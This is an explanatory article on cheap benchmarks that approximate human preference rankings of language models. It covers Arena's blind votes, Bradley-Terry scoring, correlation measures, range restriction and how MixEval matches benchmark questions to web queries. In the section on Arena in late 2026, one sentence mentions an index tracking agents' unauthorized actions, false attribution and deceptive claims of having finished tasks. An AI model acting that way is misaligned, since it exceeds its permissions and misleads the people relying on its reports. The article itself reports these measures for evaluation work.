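# Cheap evaluations of language models that approximate human preference rankings

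## The human rankings that cheap tests try to reproduce

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text in reply to a request. New models come out constantly, and the people who build them or choose between them need to know which gives better answers. The most direct way to find out is to have many people use the models and compare the answers. That is slow and expensive, so researchers have built proxy evaluations, which are cheap tests whose scores stand in for human judgement of a model's answers.

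These proxies most often try to reproduce the human preference ranking from Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote, and the site uses the votes to rank the models. A proxy is useful to the extent that it puts models in roughly the same order for much less money.

### Requests without an answer key

If someone asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol, a program can check the reply against a stored number. But much of what people ask for, such as a letter to a landlord about a damp wall or advice on whether to take a job in another city, has many possible good replies, and two of them might not share a sentence. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, the post that introduced the site and its first results, explained that they turned to human voters because it is very hard to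 write a program that grades such replies. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the site's founding paper, added that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is sometimes unattainable.

On Arena, people only choose which of two answers is better. Chiang and colleagues thought it too difficult to get a large crowd to score answers by the same standard, since one person might give seven out of ten to an answer that another would give five.

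Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe the procedure in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. A visitor writes a prompt on any subject. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast after seeing the names do not count towards the ranking. The founders also filtered out conversations in which a word such as "GPT" or "Anthropic" might have revealed a model's identity.

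By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. About 77% of the conversations were in English, and conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most voters judged a single reply from each model. The votes have biases, and voters' standards change over time. Chen and colleagues found that people chose "both are bad" more and more often for pairs of models that had not changed, though the models' ranking stayed the same.

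### From votes to scores

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking. Fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs, and some of those pairs hardly ever meet. Arena fills the gaps with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assigns each model a single number and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ra − Rb)/400))

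Here Ra and Rb are the two models' Arena scores. People often call them Elo ratings, after the chess system that uses the same curve.

With equal scores the exponent is zero and each side wins half the time. If A is 35 points ahead, 10^(−35/400) is about 0.82, and 1/1.82 gives A a 55% chance. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and it takes 400 points to reach 91%. On the site's first leaderboard, in May 2023, vicuna-13b stood at 1169 and llama-13b at 932, so the formula predicts that vicuna-13b would win about 80% of their decisive encounters. Only the gaps carry information: adding 500 points to every model would change no prediction. (Chiang and colleagues write the formula with *e* in place of 10 and without the 400. One unit on their scale is about 174 points on the familiar one.)

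The site chooses the scores that make the observed votes most probable. If there are only two models and A wins 640 of 1,000 decisive votes, the best-fitting gap is 100 points. With more models, the fit also uses indirect evidence. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C, even if voters have never compared A and C directly. Ties need an extra rule, such as counting a tie as half a win for each model.

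Arena at first used the Elo procedure from chess, which adjusts both models' ratings after every game by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. The final ratings therefore depended partly on the order of the games. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update from the research group that then ran the site, announced the move to Bradley-Terry, which gave more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals. People continued to call the ratings "Elo" after the change.

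Arena also reweights votes to correct for showing new and leading models more often than others. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its leaderboard policy as of April 2026, Arena promises that the scores stay unbiased however it sets those frequencies. But reweighting the pairings cannot make the voters typical of all users, or their prompts typical of all prompts. A single score per model also averages over the mix of topics and requests that voters bring, which researchers call the query distribution. A model that is excellent at code but poor at condolence letters would rise or fall in the ranking as that mix changed.

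Arena prints a confidence interval next to each score. In the founding paper's method, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share a rank when the votes don't clearly separate them. The company, then still named LMArena, released its ranking code as a package called Arena-Rank, which anyone can run on the portion of the votes that the company publishes.

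### Arena in late 2026

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its founders incorporated it as a company in April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that by June 2026 visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons and annualized revenue had reached $100 million. Arena earns this revenue by selling detailed performance analyses to AI developers and other businesses, so some of its customers are companies whose models it ranks. In October 2026 it announced another $200 million of investment at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

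Arena's leaderboards now cover images, video, web search and web development as well as text. The largest departure from the original design is Agent Mode, which opened in June 2026. In this mode, a model works through a multi-step task using tools such as web search and a protected environment for running code. Arena's *Empowering Users to Get More Done With Agent Mode* reports that the site has an audience of tens of millions of people and that coding makes up 29% of the agent tasks. The agent leaderboard draws on what people write back to the agent, whether they mark the task as a success, and whether they download the resulting file. In October the company added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of having finished, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*.

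These measurements differ from a blind vote on two chat answers, so a proxy's close match with the text ranking does not show that it can also reproduce the agent ranking.

### What a human ranking costs

Halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. If two models were compared only with each other, about 380 decisive votes would be enough to distinguish a 55% win rate (a 35-point lead) from a coin toss at the usual 95% confidence level. A 10-point lead (a 51.4% win rate) would take about 4,600 votes, and a 5-point lead about 18,500.

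*MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a benchmark of existing test questions matched to real user queries, estimated that ranking one model on Arena would cost about $2,936. This is the figure people quote. It assumes $0.05 a vote, a price taken from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and so implies about 58,700 votes.

The $2,936 estimate is high, and is best read as what a very precise ranking would have cost in 2024 for someone who had to pay the voters. Arena doesn't pay its voters. Chiang and colleagues reported an average of about 8,000 votes per model, which would cost $400 at the same price per vote. Arena's current policy allows it to list a model once the rating has stabilized, with a minimum of 1,000 votes and typically more.

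Even so, relying on human votes is a problem for anyone who evaluates often. Comparing fifty intermediate versions of a model during training would cost about $147,000 at Ni and colleagues' price. The delay may be a bigger problem than the cost. In early 2024 the whole site received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day, so collecting 58,700 votes would have taken all of its traffic for one or two months. Traffic has grown a great deal since then, but when Arena introduced its own automatic scoring system in July 2026, it said that human votes still took days, while the automatic score took under an hour. A human ranking also can't be repeated exactly, because a second round would involve different people and different prompts.

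### Two kinds of cheap test

A ground-truth benchmark is a test whose questions have fixed correct answers. MMLU, a widely used example, consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 topics. Others consist of school mathematics problems or programming exercises that a program can check. Such tests are cheap, anyone can rerun them, and the grading doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But they leave out open-ended requests, such as writing a letter to a landlord, and their topics depend on the exams or datasets the questions came from, which may look little like what people ask chatbots. A model that answers more chemistry questions correctly may well give better advice about a job offer too, if both depend on some general competence, but this has to be tested with data.

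The alternative is to keep the open-ended prompts but replace the human voter with a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, either by scoring them one at a time or by choosing between two. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two early tests of this kind, used GPT-4 to approximate human judgement. Such tests can again include requests for advice and drafting, but the judge introduces its own biases. Arena reported in September 2026 that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Using a strong judge also costs money for every answer graded, and Ni and colleagues argue that this expense keeps the sets of prompts small and their coverage limited.

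Both kinds of test become less reliable over time, partly because of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the web, where benchmarks are published. A model may answer a question correctly from memory if the question was in its training data, and its score then overstates how well it can answer new ones. Open-ended prompts are vulnerable too, since the training data can include good answers to the same prompts the judge will grade the model on. Arena is better protected because its visitors keep writing new prompts. The company, writing as LMArena, said that around 70% of prompts each month were new.

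The other cause is saturation, which happens when the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. If two models get 97% and 98% on a test of 1,000 questions, they differ by ten questions, with a margin of error of about 14 questions either way, so the test cannot establish which is better. A stronger model could gain at most two more percentage points. The formula for ranking models from paired comparisons, by contrast, sets no upper limit on their ratings. Chen and colleagues calculated that the average model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023, a gap of about 220 rating points. But voters find good models harder to compare as the flaws that separate them become subtler.

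### The two questions for a proxy

To check whether a cheap test puts models in the same order as people do, researchers usually compute a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how similar two orderings are. Ni and colleagues, for instance, reported a correlation of 0.96 between Arena's scores and those from the harder version of their benchmark.

High agreement with the human ranking can still be of little help in choosing a model, because it depends on which models were compared. The nine models on Arena's first leaderboard spanned 311 points, and the formula gives the top one an 86% chance of beating the bottom one. A fairly crude test could sort much of that list. For two leading models 10 points apart, the expected split is 51.4% to 48.6%, and a test that perfectly separates strong models from weak ones may do no better than guessing between them. So the second question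 is whether the proxy correctly orders the models someone is choosing between.

Arena produces its automatic scores, called AutoEval, with a model it trained on millions of its own votes to predict which answer people would prefer. On models released after April 2026, the scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the human scores, but their accuracy in head-to-head comparisons depended on the gap between the models. AutoEval picked the better model every time when the true gap was above 15 points, and more than 90% of the time when it was above 10. Within 5 points, the confidence intervals from the live votes overlapped, so there was no dependable human verdict to match.

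## How agreement with a human ranking is measured

Ni and colleagues calculated their 0.96 from the models that had both an Arena score and a score on MixEval-Hard, the harder version of their benchmark. Such a figure depends on the formula, the models and the human ranking used as the reference, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

### Three correlation coefficients

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. If x is a model's score on the cheap test, y is its Arena score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models, then

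r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The numerator is large when models well above average on one test are also well above average on the other. Dividing by the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1, and the result is 1 only if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of scores. When there are no ties it simplifies to

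ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The sizes of the gaps between scores no longer matter. Because the formula squares the differences, a single badly misplaced model can do a lot of damage. Of the 34 models in Ni and colleagues' results that have an Arena score, Claude 3 Haiku comes 19th on MixEval-Hard and 10th on Arena, and it accounts for almost half of the total Σd².

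Kendall's correlation counts pairs of models. If C is the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is the easiest of the three to interpret because, without ties, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.8 therefore means that the cheap test agrees with the human ranking on 90% of pairs.

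The five models at the top of MixEval-Hard in 2024 make a small example:

| Model | MixEval-Hard score | Arena score | MixEval-Hard rank | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 1287 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 63.5 | 1248 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62.6 | 1256 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7 | 1258 | 4 | 2 |
| Yi-Large | 56.8 | 1239 | 5 | 5 |

Two models each differ by two places between the lists, so Σd² is 4 + 4 = 8 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Five models make ten pairs, and the tests give opposite orders for the three pairs formed by Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Kendall's correlation is therefore (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Pearson's correlation is 0.66, nearly all of it due to GPT-4o and Yi-Large, which are at the two ends of both lists.

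### Range restriction

The same benchmark gives a correlation of 0.6 for these five models and 0.96 for the full list, mainly because the five are closer together. The 34 models span 360 Arena points and the top five span only 48, so errors of the same size reorder the leaders much more easily. This fall in a correlation when only models of similar quality are compared is called range restriction. Ni and colleagues calculated the 0.96 with Arena's ranking of 1 May 2024, and the scores above are from 27 May, but the date makes little difference, since the later scores give 0.97 for the 34 models.

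If the test's errors are about equally large for all models, a standard formula predicts the fall:

r(narrow) = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation over the full range, and u is the standard deviation of Arena scores in the narrow group divided by the standard deviation in the full list. For the top five, u is about 0.2, so an r of 0.96 gives 0.57. This check is rough, since the formula is for Pearson's correlation and the 0.96 is Spearman's, but it suggests that a test with a correlation of 0.96 overall should reach about 0.6 among the leaders.

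The 0.6 is also very uncertain, because it comes from only five models. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and 21 of those give a Spearman correlation of 0.6 or more, so a random order would do this well 17.5% of the time. The usual approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.6 from five models runs from −0.6 to 0.97. The correlation also varies widely among other groups of five from the same 34 models. The models in 15th to 19th place on MixEval-Hard give a correlation of exactly 0, and those in 26th to 30th place give exactly 1. Five models spread across the list also give exactly 1: GPT-4o, Command R+, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and Qwen1.5-4B-Chat.

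The choice of models can even reverse the sign of a correlation. *BenchScope* (2026), a study of how much benchmarks overlap, gives a Spearman correlation of −0.635 between a mathematics test (MATH) and a reasoning test (MuSR) for 188 mostly well-known models, but about +0.5 across a wide range of model sizes. The 95% interval for the negative figure is narrow, at −0.71 to −0.54, but it only covers chance variation in sampling models within one group, not the choice of group.

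### How much the researcher's choices matter

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, measured the effect of such choices. They gathered results for more than 200 models on over 40 benchmarks, including Arena, and calculated the agreement between benchmarks under different settings. They also released their method as a software package, BenchBench.

The choice of reference benchmark made a large difference. With 20 randomly chosen models, AlpacaEval had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, though all three are supposed to measure the general quality of a chatbot's answers. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines several ground-truth benchmarks, reached 0.81 with MMLU and 0.36 with Arena. (MMLU is one of its components, so the 0.81 is partly a correlation of MMLU with itself.)

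The correlation also depended on the number of models. With the smallest groups, its standard deviation across random selections approached 0.25. The Kendall correlation between Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. Ni and colleagues also checked Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model judge grades responses to difficult user prompts. When they included every model on the Arena-Hard leaderboard, they got a different correlation with Arena from the one its developers had announced. They suspected that the developers had left some models out.

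Perlitz and colleagues also compared random groups of models with groups of neighbours in the ranking. Neighbours gave lower correlations, and the difference was larger in small groups, as expected from range restriction. The average Kendall correlation was just under 0.5 among the weakest models, below 0.2 in the middle of the ranking and around 0.3 at the top. The weakest models' scores were more spread out, which may explain why correlations between benchmarks were highest for them.

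Correlation coefficients are not interchangeable. Perlitz and colleagues estimated that Kendall's rank correlation is about 0.2 lower than Pearson's score correlation for the same data, yet some researchers had applied the same cut-off, such as 0.8, to both. The line Perlitz and colleagues fitted (Pearson = 0.86 × Kendall + 0.21) implies that the gap narrows as agreement improves, to about 0.11 at a Kendall correlation of 0.7.

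They made four recommendations:

- Compare the new test with an average of several suitable benchmarks, not with a single one.
- Use at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range.
- Judge the resulting correlation against the correlations that other benchmarks reach with the same reference, not against a fixed cut-off.
- Report agreement separately for groups of, say, 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.

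Without any of this advice, the results had a standard deviation of 0.31. The averaged reference and the relative cut-off each cut it to 0.23 alone, and better selection of models cut it to 0.20. All three together cut it to 0.10.

A smaller spread means that two researchers are more likely to get the same answer, but not necessarily the one they need. Averaging several benchmarks to form the reference is sensible when evaluating a benchmark meant to measure general ability. But a proxy for human votes has to match human votes, and mixing Arena with MMLU would change what the proxy is supposed to match.

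The relative cut-off is harder to defend. Under this rule, a benchmark "agrees" with the reference if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. If those correlations follow a bell curve, about 84% of benchmarks will pass, even if all of them correlate poorly with the reference. If the average correlation with Arena were 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.15, a test with a Kendall correlation of 0.26 would pass despite disagreeing with the voters on 37% of pairs. With an average of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a test at 0.92 would fail. The rule can identify a test that is unusually bad for its kind, but someone deciding whether to skip the human votes needs to know how many pairs the test will get wrong.

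### Which human ranking, and which models

Arena has several rankings, so a reported correlation with Arena is hard to interpret unless the ranking is specified. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* and tested it on 20 models. Its Spearman correlation was 0.932 with Arena's ranking for English prompts and 0.967 with the ranking for hard English prompts, which are more like the benchmark's own prompts. The correlation rose to 0.986, the figure quoted in the abstract, when they also applied style control, a statistical adjustment that removes the effect of answer length and formatting, to both the votes and the judge's verdicts. AlpacaEval's correlation, however, was lower with the style-controlled ranking for hard prompts (0.881) than with the ordinary English ranking (0.919).

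Agreement also depends on who votes. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark scores with votes from a separate arena for Basque. Tests originally written in Basque matched the votes best. English benchmarks had a positive but not statistically significant correlation with the votes on average, and Spanish benchmarks had no correlation.

High agreement can also come from a shared scoring method. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that using a model judge for two benchmarks predicted similar rankings more strongly than measuring the same concept did. This is a reason to be wary when developers validate one model-judged test against another, since the agreement may come from scoring tendencies the judges share and be weak evidence about human preferences.

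The 53 models in the same study belong to only 31 families. Models in the same family tend to have similar strengths, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Most validations don't account for this, but Desai and colleagues resampled whole families when they calculated confidence intervals. A validation on 20 models from six developers may need a wider interval than the one reported.

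### Measures that take uncertainty into account

A rank correlation treats every score as exact. If two models differ by a tenth of a point, one ranks higher, even if a second test with different questions would not reproduce the difference. Li and colleagues proposed three measures that avoid this problem.

All three begin with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a score would change with different prompts. The researcher draws prompts at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, then recalculates every model's score on it. After 100 rounds, the range covering the middle 95% of a model's scores is its confidence interval.

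**Separability** is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. MixEval-Hard has 1,000 questions, so a simple calculation gives each of the five scores in the example a margin of about three points either way. Separability is then 20%, because only two of the ten pairs have intervals that don't overlap (Yi-Large against GPT-4o, and Yi-Large against Claude 3 Opus). A direct test of the difference between two scores is less strict and would separate five of the ten pairs, since two scores are unlikely to be off by their full margins in opposite directions at once.

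**Agreement with confidence** compares two benchmarks on each pair of models. A pair scores 1 if both benchmarks separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them. The metric is the average score over the pairs.

The **pair rank Brier score** measures how well a benchmark predicts the order of each pair of models in a human ranking. For each pair, the bootstrap gives a probability P that model A scores lower than model B. The outcome O is 1 if A is lower in the human ranking and 0 if it isn't. The score is the average of (P − O)² over all pairs, so lower is better. A prediction made with 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. At 60% confidence, the errors are 0.16 and 0.36. A benchmark that always gave even odds would score 0.25.

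Li and colleagues calculated these measures for three model-judge tests, using the same 20 models and Arena's English ranking of April 2024:

| Measure | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.899 | 0.919 | 0.932 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.642 | 0.779 | 0.800 |
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Agreement with confidence | 26.6% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
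| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.069 |

The three tests look almost equally good by Spearman's correlation. But MT-Bench could separate only about 43 of the 190 model pairs (23%), while Arena's own votes separated 85.8%. Comparing two of these models with MT-Bench would usually not have given a clear answer, which cannot be seen from a correlation of 0.899.

However, the agreement figures don't quite fit the definition. If unseparated pairs score 0, MT-Bench's average over all pairs can't be higher than 22.6%, the share it separates, yet the table has 26.6%. Presumably the average covers only the pairs that Arena separates, which would be about 163 of the 190. In that case 26.6% is roughly the most that a test with 43 separated pairs could get (43/163 is 26.4%). MT-Bench would then have agreed with Arena on nearly every pair it could separate, and its low figure would be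 due to the many pairs it couldn't. The Brier scores also suggest this, since MT-Bench does slightly better than AlpacaEval, which separates far more pairs, because the Brier score penalizes a wrong forecast only slightly more than a right one when the forecast is near 50%.

The Brier score also has a weakness, because it treats the human ranking as certain. In the five-model example, Gemini 1.5 Pro leads GPT-4 Turbo by two Arena points, which corresponds to a 50.3% win rate. A benchmark that ranked GPT-4 Turbo higher with high confidence would receive nearly the full penalty, even though the votes hardly favour either model.

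More test material usually improves separability. In *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for reasoning about tables, separability ranged from 38% to 71% on individual datasets and reached 79% on all of them together. Among the best models, however, separability can still be close to zero. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, ran significance tests on the published results of other benchmarks and found no significant difference between any two neighbouring models, or any two of the top five, on any of them. The study had only total scores. Results for each question would have allowed a paired test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong and can often detect smaller differences.

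The confidence intervals can be too narrow. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that results from repeated runs of the same test varied more than standard methods assume, so those methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. The rankings stayed almost identical (the correlation was at least 0.995), but the underestimate matters most when comparing two particular models.

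Bootstrap intervals for a model's rank can be unreliable when models are tied. In simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), they contained the true rank 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Neuhof and Benjamini instead test every pair of models, correct for the number of tests, and count how many models are significantly better or worse than each one. If three of 20 models are significantly better than a given model and ten are significantly worse, its interval runs from 4th to 10th. These intervals contained the true rank about 98% of the time even with ties, and the method also works on votes like Arena's.

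### Scoring only the close pairs

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, dealt with range restriction more directly, by leaving the easy pairs out. Their version of Kendall's correlation has an adjustable limit u. It counts only pairs whose Arena scores are at most u points apart, and among those only pairs whose Arena confidence intervals don't overlap, so that a proxy isn't marked down for missing a difference that the voters couldn't establish either. With C and D counted over these pairs alone, the formula is

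τ(u) = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of ties in the automatic and the human ranking. If there are no ties, this is just (C − D)/(C + D).

In the five-model example, six pairs of models are within 20 Arena points. MixEval-Hard puts three of these pairs in Arena's order and three in the opposite order, so the correlation falls from 0.4 over all pairs to 0 over these six. This calculation leaves out the condition on confidence intervals, which would probably remove some of the six. Gao and colleagues found a similar fall on a larger scale. Rankings by a strong model judge had a Spearman correlation above 0.90 with Arena over all models, but agreement dropped sharply when they kept only the close pairs. Developers often need to compare models this close, such as two versions from the same training run.

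Gao and colleagues also checked the common shortcut of picking a model judge by how often it chooses the same answer as a person. The judges that agreed with people most often on single answers did not always produce the best rankings of models. A judge that makes many random mistakes can still rank models well because the mistakes average out over hundreds of prompts, but a small, steady preference for one model's style does not average out.

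The share of pairs in the right order is useful to report alongside the correlation. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports both. Its target ranking came from reward models rather than people. Reward models are programs trained to predict which answers a person or another model would prefer. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the combined score on five standard benchmarks put 54.2% of pairs in the target order for helpfulness, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The Spearman correlation was 0.154 ± 0.165. Giving more weight to the questions that best predicted the preferences raised the figures to 77.8% and 0.707.

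The reported margin on the 54.2% is just one percentage point. That would be right for about 10,000 independent pairs, but the margin on the correlation implies that the pairs come from only about 140 models. Each model appears in well over a hundred pairs, and misplacing one makes many of those pairs wrong together, so the true margin must be much wider.

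## How MixEval matches benchmark questions to real user queries

Gutierrez and colleagues reweighted old benchmark questions by how well each one predicted preferences. MixEval, the benchmark behind the 0.96 correlation with Arena, also reuses old questions but chooses them without preference data. It selects the questions most similar to those people have asked on the web and grades each reply against the original benchmark's answer. *Don't Build Random Evals* (Ni, 2024), by MixEval's lead author, describes any model evaluation as an efficient proxy for the model's performance in real use. MixEval relies on the assumption that a fixed-answer question on the right topic can stand in for an open-ended request.

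### Finding queries on the web

The queries come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Most of its text is not queries, so Ni and colleagues first had to build a detector to find them. They made two test sets to measure how well a detector worked. One combined user queries they had collected with ordinary text from sources such as Wikipedia, and the other contained examples they picked by hand.

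Just asking open models to spot the queries worked badly. With a carefully written prompt, however, the open model Vicuna 33B found more than 99% of the queries in the test sets. Ni and colleagues ran it on part of Common Crawl and got about 20,000 candidates, some of which were not queries. GPT-4, a stronger and more expensive model, then labelled each candidate as a query or not, and Ni and colleagues trained Vicuna on those labels. The retrained detector still found over 99% of the queries in the test sets, and more than 98% of the sentences it flagged were real queries. It extracted 2 million queries from Common Crawl. GPT-4 Turbo then filtered these and sorted them by the kind of input and output they needed, and Ni and colleagues kept the ones that needed only text.

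*MixEval* describes the 2 million as coming from the entire Common Crawl. *MixEval-X* (Ni, Song and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that uses the same detector for images, video and audio, gives the same number for a subset of it. The subset is more plausible, because the full archive contains billions of pages.

The 98% probably overstates the detector's accuracy on the open web, where queries are much rarer than in a test set. If half the test sentences were queries, the detector's results would mean that it wrongly flags about 2% of other sentences. At that rate, if only one web sentence in 100 is a query, then among 10,000 sentences it would find 99 of the 100 queries but also flag about 200 other sentences, so only a third of the sentences it flagged would be queries. The last filter, by GPT-4 Turbo, may therefore have removed more non-queries than the test results suggest.

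MixEval draws its queries from web pages rather than from collections of real chatbot conversations. Ni and colleagues argue that the web reflects the largest population, 5.4 billion internet users, while the conversation datasets they examined came from between 130,000 and 210,000 people. They also found that ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, resembles the web queries more than the smaller datasets do, which they attribute to ChatGPT's 100 million users. These numbers make the argument look stronger than it is, because most internet users did not write any of the 2 million queries and most ChatGPT users never shared a conversation. People also wrote many of the web questions for other people, on a forum or in a quiz, and might have worded them differently for a chatbot.

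Ni and colleagues concede that MixEval has some bias, since the detector makes mistakes and both Common Crawl and the people who write on the web are unrepresentative. They also found that Arena's prompts are more technical than the web queries, so MixEval doesn't imitate the prompts behind the ranking it is supposed to predict.

### Matching each query to a question

MixEval then replaces each query with an existing question that has a known answer. Ni and colleagues pooled the development and test questions of 18 benchmarks. Twelve are general, including MMLU, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and DROP (questions about a short passage). The other six cover mathematics, programming, everyday physics and social situations.

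To compare a query with a question, they convert both into embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a small language model computes from a sentence, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If e(q) is the embedding of query q and e(b) the embedding of benchmark item b, both scaled to length 1, then their similarity is the dot product

S(q, b) = e(q) · e(b)

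which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The item that replaces the query is the most similar one in the pool B:

f(q) = argmax S(q, b) over all b in B, subject to θ

The condition θ is a length limit. Some items come with a passage to read, and θ excludes those whose passage is too long.

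A user might ask, "what do you call the little stone piles people leave on hiking paths". The MixEval data on Hugging Face includes a TriviaQA question about the word for a pile of rocks marking a hiking trail, with "cairn" among the accepted answers. The query's similarity to this question might be 0.8, compared with 0.1 for another question in the data, about which acid apples contain (the query and both scores are invented). MixEval would then test models on the cairn question, which covers nearly the same knowledge as the query.

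A request for a letter to a landlord about a damp wall would get a worse match. The pool contains no letter-writing tasks, so the nearest item might be a law-exam question about who has to pay for repairs, which is on the same topic but is a different task. The formula also sets no minimum similarity, so every query gets a match, however poor.

The matching can thus reproduce the topics of real queries much better than the kinds of request. Ni and colleagues checked the match by plotting queries and benchmark questions on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings, where MixEval overlapped with the web queries more than any other benchmark did. But the map mainly reflects topics, as they note, so it is a weak test of whether the kinds of request match. Some of the overlap is also expected, because MixEval's questions were selected as the closest available to the queries. The overlap does show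 that the pool covers most of the topics people ask about, since a narrower pool would not have produced it.

The result is a test of 4,000 questions. They average 23 tokens (words or pieces of words), and about 95% are in English.

### Grading against the stored answer

Some of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest are free-form, so the model writes its own answer. In both cases a program has to work out what the model answered, which is hard because models phrase their answers differently. One model replies "B", another writes a paragraph that ends in B, and a third restates the option in its own words. Ni and colleagues found that fixed text-matching rules misread many replies, especially free-form ones, so they used GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, a small and cheap model by the standards of 2024.

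For a multiple-choice question, GPT-3.5 Turbo only extracts the letter of the chosen option. For a free-form question, it receives the question, the accepted answers and the reply, but not the passage, and scores the reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The instructions include worked examples. In one, the accepted answer is 375,000 tokens of a cryptocurrency, and the reply "3/8 million" gets 1. In another, the question is which car appears in the film *Christine*. The accepted answer is a 1958 Plymouth Fury, and the reply "Christine" gets 0.5.

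GPT-3.5 Turbo is therefore a very restricted model judge. It has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, so a confident tone or a long reply should have little effect on the score. It still uses some judgement, as the half mark for "Christine" shows. Its instructions are to treat every stored answer as correct, which is a problem when a stored answer is wrong. For example, one of the DROP questions on Hugging Face asks which of two cities in Laos is cooler in April, but the list of accepted answers contains both cities, so a model gets full marks for naming either one.

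Ni and colleagues considered training a judge on Arena votes instead. They rejected this because they expected fixed answers to be cheaper, faster and easier to interpret, and because a judge without an answer key has to be at least as capable as the models it grades. Arena has since taken that approach with AutoEval.

### MixEval-Hard

By spring 2024 the best models already answered more than 88% of MixEval correctly. To separate them better, Ni and colleagues selected 1,000 harder questions from the 4,000. Each question i gets a difficulty score

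ξᵢ = Σⱼ μⱼ Aᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is model j's accuracy on the whole of MixEval, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if model j got question i wrong and 0 if it got it right. A mistake by a strong model therefore counts for more than a mistake by a weak one.

Suppose three models have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. A question that the first and third get wrong scores 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. A question that only the third gets wrong scores 0.6, and one that all three get wrong scores 2.3.

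The difficulty score sets the chance of drawing each question:

p(i) = e^(λξᵢ) / Σₖ e^(λξₖ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all 4,000 questions, so the probabilities add up to 1. The constant λ controls how strongly the draw favours difficult questions. At λ = 0, every question is equally likely to be drawn. At λ = 2, the question that scored 1.5 is about six times as likely to be drawn as the one that scored 0.6, since e^(2 × 0.9) is about 6.

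If difficulty were the only criterion, the hard set might fill up with mathematics and logic puzzles and no longer resemble what people ask. So after each draw, the procedure measures how far the topics of the hard set, with the new question included, would lie from those of MixEval as a whole. It keeps the question only if this distance α stays within a limit τ:

α(hard set + new question, MixEval) ≤ τ

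Otherwise it rejects the question and draws another, until it has 1,000.

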